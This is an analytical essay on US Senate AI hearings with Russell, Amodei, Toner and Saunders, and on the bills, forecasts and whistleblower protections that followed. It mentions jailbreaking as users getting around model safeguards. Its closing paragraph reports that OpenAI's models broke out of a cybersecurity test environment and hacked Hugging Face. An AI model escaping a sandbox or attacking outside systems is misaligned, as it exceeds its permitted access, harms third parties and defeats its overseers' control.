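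In July 2023 the public evidence was thin. Russell's written statement cited a class exercise at MIT in which chatbots gave students alarming advice about pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added. Amodei's claim addressed that problem because it was about knowledge that a search would not find. But outsiders could not check his claim without the details of Anthropic's study, and publishing those might have helped an attacker. His proposal to have government experts run the tests is a reasonable solution.

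### How the forecasts turned out

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026. The first two controlled studies came out in January 2024. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had teams plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. In OpenAI's trial of 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was also not statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023, which Amodei had called unreliable, so they are weak evidence about his forecast.

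Developers' own assessments changed in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It had not established that the model could. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous biology requests and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic applied the same standard to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

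Evidence from laboratories was less alarming. Early in 2026 the research group Active Site reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in mid-2025. Those with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete the core sequence than those with only the internet, though they did slightly better on most individual tasks.

Amodei was therefore roughly right about when developers would start to treat the danger as real. These studies do not show that AI could fill in "all the missing pieces" for a novice, although models have improved since the trial. The forecast is hard to score because a "substantial risk" can exist without an attack. The written version also applied only if guardrails were not put in place, and developers did introduce some. Senators could have checked the forecast if he had named a particular test and the result he expected by 2026.

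Some of Russell's doubts about language models are out of date. He wrote that they could not deliberate for long before answering and that they still could not add long numbers correctly. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 go far beyond addition. His broader view, that more data and computing power would probably not produce AGI on their own, is harder to judge because companies also changed their training methods.

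### From the framework to a bill

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework came out in September 2023, about six weeks after the hearing. It proposed an oversight body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Its transparency rules called for telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and for reporting serious failures publicly.

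The witnesses had supported much of this, but most of it was already on the senators' agenda. Axios noted that Hawley's principles, released in June, included licensing and a right to sue. Blumenthal listed licensing, outside testing and disclosure before any witness spoke in July. By then he had read their written statements and talked to Amodei about testing, so the witnesses may still have influenced him. But Altman had asked for licensing in May, so that idea cannot have come from the July panel. The hearing probably gave the senators expert support for a plan they already had, and more detail on topics such as testing.

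On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted the bill with earlier voluntary commitments.

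The bill is weaker than the framework in one important respect, because it does not create a licence and would require developers to take the tests but not to pass them. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency.

Its threshold could also become outdated. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a developer could match a model at the threshold with half the computing power a year later. By the end of the programme's seven years, less than 1 percent of the original computing power would be enough. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by law.

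The bill covers several dangers the witnesses described, including loss of control and self-replication, but these were common concerns by 2025. It leaves out their more distinctive proposals, such as Russell's recalls and Bengio's network of international laboratories, and it gives the testing to the Department of Energy instead of NIST, the federal standards agency Amodei had suggested. It is therefore hard to trace the bill to any of the three.

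The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the tracking site Legisletter lists no later action on its page for *S. 2938*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of the committee who had questioned Russell in 2023, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but industry opposition could still stop it. The committee's top Democrat has proposed her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

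In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were also discussing a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. A power to block unsafe models would be closer to what Amodei requested in 2023 than the tests in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

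## Helen Toner and William Saunders, September 2024: testimony from former insiders

On September 17, 2024, the subcommittee heard from four people who had left AI or technology companies, or their boards. The senators described the hearing as their sixth on AI in that Congress in an announcement distributed by Publicnow (2024).

In 2021, Helen Toner joined the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI. She left in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days. When she testified, she was a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could understand and control advanced AI, and had resigned in February 2024. The other witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who worked at Hugging Face, a platform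 for sharing AI models, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

Hawley said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said, and that with these witnesses "we start to test those promises".

### What they were free to say

Toner had seen how OpenAI's leaders dealt with their board, but she still owed the company confidentiality. She told Hawley she would answer as far as she could without breaching it.

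Saunders, who knew the daily work of a safety team, testified that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose their equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that his former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A company spokesperson says in Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* that OpenAI has removed the non-disparagement terms. Saunders could therefore criticise OpenAI openly by September. He presumably still could not disclose trade secrets, and he gave no technical details of the security flaws he described.

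### Toner's written argument and her spoken one

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) is six pages long, with its main sentences in bold so that busy staff members could follow the argument by skimming. Toner's footnotes quoted company leaders. Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and Altman had described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Quoting them was a good way to give evidence without breaching confidentiality, because anyone could check the sources.

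Toner wrote that nobody had a sound scientific method for measuring how close AI was to AGI or how dangerous it was. She called current safety methods "bandaids" that would probably fail as systems became smarter. Because companies had to beat their competitors and raise billions of dollars, she wrote, some let the launch date determine how much safety work they did. She asked readers to imagine planning rocket launches the same way.

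In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Toner's spoken opening is about 870 words long. She left out the rockets, the quotations and a closing note on China, and concentrated on the gap between how outsiders and insiders saw AGI. She said outsiders treated it as science fiction or marketing, but many people inside the leading companies expected it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of these insiders also thought it could cause human extinction.

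She then parodied the companies' case against regulation. In her version, the companies admit that they don't understand how their systems work or how to prevent massive harm, and that profit and competition drive their decisions, but add, "we promise we're being extra, extra safe". No company had put it that way, so the parody was unfair as an account of their position. But it made the sound point that science too immature to support rules is also too immature to support a company's assurance that its product is safe.

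In her opening, Toner listed her six proposals in about 70 words. She wanted transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, research on measuring AI and making it safe, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government, and clearer liability. Her written testimony gave more detail for the people who draft laws. For example, she suggested that a federal authority could license auditors, and that Congress could write into law the reporting rules for advanced AI that the Commerce Department had proposed days earlier. She also praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework in writing but did not mention it in her opening.

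### Saunders's speech and the letter

Saunders labelled the first part of *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) "Oral Testimony" and delivered that part, roughly 700 words long, with only small changes.

The rest of his statement was "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed in June. It asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

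Saunders opened by saying that he had trained for years in high school for an international programming competition. OpenAI's new model, he said, had just gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal, "doing better than me". He thought it plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years".

Saunders's most serious allegation was that, for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have allowed him or hundreds of other employees to get past access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said the company had repeatedly put fast releases ahead of rigorous testing. He endorsed the independent oversight body and transparency rules in the senators' framework.

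### Questions about OpenAI's promises

Blumenthal had read the written statements closely. In his opening remarks he used Harris's image of horses leaving the barn and cited "one to three years" as the latest prediction for AGI. Toner had attributed that range to some people in the industry but had not adopted it herself.

When the questions began, Blumenthal read aloud a sentence that Toner had left out of her speech. She had written that her time on OpenAI's board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". He acknowledged limits on what she could discuss and asked what she had in mind.

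Toner answered with two incidents that journalists had already reported. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments. The first incident was mainly Microsoft's breach, and the second happened after Toner had left. She added an insider's judgment that these incidents were typical, but the senators could not test that judgment.

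Hawley reminded Toner that she had publicly accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She had been blunter in a podcast interview, which *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* quotes, saying that the four directors who fired Altman "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Under oath, she described the processes themselves and said that the expert in charge of a newer one had reportedly been moved to another job.

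Hawley then read Altman's 2023 assurances about safety testing and independent audits to Toner and asked whether they were accurate in her experience. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but the important questions were how much was enough and who decided. A company could involve its safety team from the start, or hand it a product a couple of weeks before the launch.

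This was a fair answer, and it probably made her criticisms more credible. But Hawley had combined testing, expert reviews, audits and monitoring in one question, so her "yes" gave little information about any of them. Marcus had already questioned the audits in his written statement, and Hawley could have learned more by asking who had audited GPT-4 and whether the auditors were free to publish their findings.

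When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said the answer depended on how fast the company's research progressed. She had "serious concerns" if its most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned otherwise.

### Kennedy and Harris

Senator John Kennedy, who had asked for plain English in 2023, was less patient with Harris. When Harris thanked him for a question, Kennedy replied, "You don't need to thank me. You can just answer it." He asked what Harris meant by provenance, the practice of marking where content comes from. Harris began to explain visible labels, hidden watermarks and digital fingerprints. Kennedy kept calling these "notice" and asked whether any company was giving proper notice. When Harris started by discussing companies' public statements, Kennedy asked for a yes or no. Harris named a Google tool and said that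 it looked good but that he hadn't tested it.

Kennedy told the panel that the American people didn't understand what the witnesses were talking about, and that many times he didn't either. Harris was clearer on licensing, which he compared to law and medicine, where people who break their profession's code can no longer practise. Kennedy understood the comparison immediately and asked what the code for AI should contain.

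### Saunders's answers

Saunders got his first question from a senator in Blumenthal's second round. Blumenthal quoted Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. When Leike left OpenAI, he said the company was not on course to solve its safety problems. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, agreed. He said OpenAI would need to stop people from stealing dangerous models and fix "jailbreaking", in which users use prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

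In later answers, Saunders explained how such problems could persist. He said OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity", which made it reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed researchers down. He said the company also promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work it could fit in. This was the most useful firsthand evidence of the hearing, because it described how the company made decisions. Yet nobody asked him how long the security flaws had lasted, whether OpenAI had fixed them, or whom he had told.

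Saunders asked for whistleblowers to have a government contact with relevant expertise and legal protection that covers risks to society as well as suspected crimes. Toner explained that the broader protection was necessary because, with so few rules on AI, a worrying practice might break no law, and an employee would have to guess whether existing protections applied.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal invited predictions about human-level AI. Saunders said he had seen "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but that it would probably take longer. This was much clearer than his earlier "plausible," which could mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance, so the 10 percent figure belonged in his opening statement.

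### Did the model win a gold medal?

Saunders gave his gold medal example under oath, but it was wrong. OpenAI had tested a model at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students, under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours to solve six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published five days before the hearing, the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) gives the medal thresholds as 217 points for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold, so the model missed a bronze by four points.

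| Condition | Submissions per problem | Score | Medal level |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Contest rules | 50 | 213 | None |
| Relaxed limit | 10,000 | 362.14 | Gold |

The gold-level score therefore required 200 times as many submissions as the rules allowed. The contest counts a competitor's best result on each part of a problem, so every extra submission is another chance to raise the score.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the model as o1-ioi, a version of the new o1 with extra training on programming, rather than the model OpenAI had just released. Engineers had also designed a way to choose which of its thousands of candidate answers to submit. Choosing 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average.

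The mistake is understandable, since OpenAI's announcement described the higher score as above the gold medal threshold. Nothing suggests that Saunders meant to mislead. But this was his main evidence that AI was advancing quickly, and neither the senators nor the other witnesses questioned it. He could have said that the model matched a typical contestant under the normal rules and passed the gold threshold with 200 times as many attempts. The result would still have been impressive, because the contestants are some of the best young programmers in their countries.

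OpenAI's systems soon did what Saunders had described. Its next model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems within the normal limit, although OpenAI ran that test after the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that an OpenAI system earned a gold-level score in the contest's 2025 online track, with 50 submissions per problem and no custom training for the event.

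### How people received the hearing

The Decoder put Saunders's estimate in its headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. The article quotes him as saying that "the public and the scientific community" must help decide how to limit the risks, but this comes from his written testimony, and he left out the scientific community when he spoke. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* also reported the three-year estimate, without the 10 percent probability, and included no reply from OpenAI.

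OpenAI had answered some of the criticism before the hearing. It had changed its departure agreements, and two members of its new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had written in *The Economist* to reject Toner's account of events at the company. They said they had commissioned an outside review of Altman's firing. These responses did not address Saunders's claim that employees could have stolen GPT-4.

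People interested in whistleblowing paid more attention to the policy proposals. Whistleblower Network News headlined its 2024 article *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, by someone who attended the hearing and had worked on whistleblower protections, listed them first among the panel's recommendations. It also praised the witnesses' analogies, but credited Harris with Toner's point that making banks pay for credit card fraud led them to invent better security.

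Mitchell was the panel's clearest sceptic about AGI. She said she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She found the idea of a system doing well at many tasks more meaningful, but she preferred to build separate systems for specific tasks, which people could test and control more easily. Harris thought the date of AGI hardly mattered for policy, because researchers worried about extinction wanted much the same rules as he did. This agreement made the panel more persuasive, because senators could support audits or whistleblower protection without deciding who was right about AGI.

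### Whistleblower protection since the hearing

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Its cosponsors included Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned the witnesses. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. This is very close to what Saunders requested. The bill also covers an "AI security vulnerability", which seems to fit the flaws he described at OpenAI. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

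The bill omits one of the letter's requests. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, wants the bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or when the danger is serious and imminent.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley reported that 22 groups had written to the health committee's chair in support. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no action after the referral. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

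Other AI legislation has also struggled. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will expire, and Grassley's bill would then have to be reintroduced. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over the majority in the new Congress.

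For now, AI employees depend on a patchwork of laws. The federal law that uses the "substantial and specific" standard covers only government workers, and Sayidali and colleagues write that most states, with New York an exception, protect only reports of illegal conduct. California's SB 53 covers AI safety warnings, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed whom the law protects. An engineer who found the kind of flaw Saunders described might have trouble showing that it met California's threshold.

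State AI laws also face a challenge from Congress, where a House proposal would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### China and the timelines in late 2026

Toner told Hawley that companies used competition with China as an all-purpose excuse to avoid regulation. She pointed out that China regulated its own AI industry heavily and that US export controls limited China's access to chips. In writing, she concluded that China was far from poised to overtake the United States.

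Two years later, American companies still have the strongest models, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind, so "far from" now looks too confident. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees said American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models. These developments don't settle Toner's argument that sensible regulation need not slow innovation, because Congress never passed the rules she proposed.

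Saunders's three years end in September 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, that will not prove him wrong, since he thought it would probably take longer. His estimate looks less extreme than it did in 2024, though many forecasters expect AGI to take longer. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Toner gave no date of her own, and the 10 or 20 years she attributed to many insiders now seems cautious.

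Saunders's warning that AI systems might conduct cyberattacks on their own has partly come true. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face after breaking out of the test environment for a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack came less than two years after he testified, though it was not the catastrophe he feared. In September, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures.
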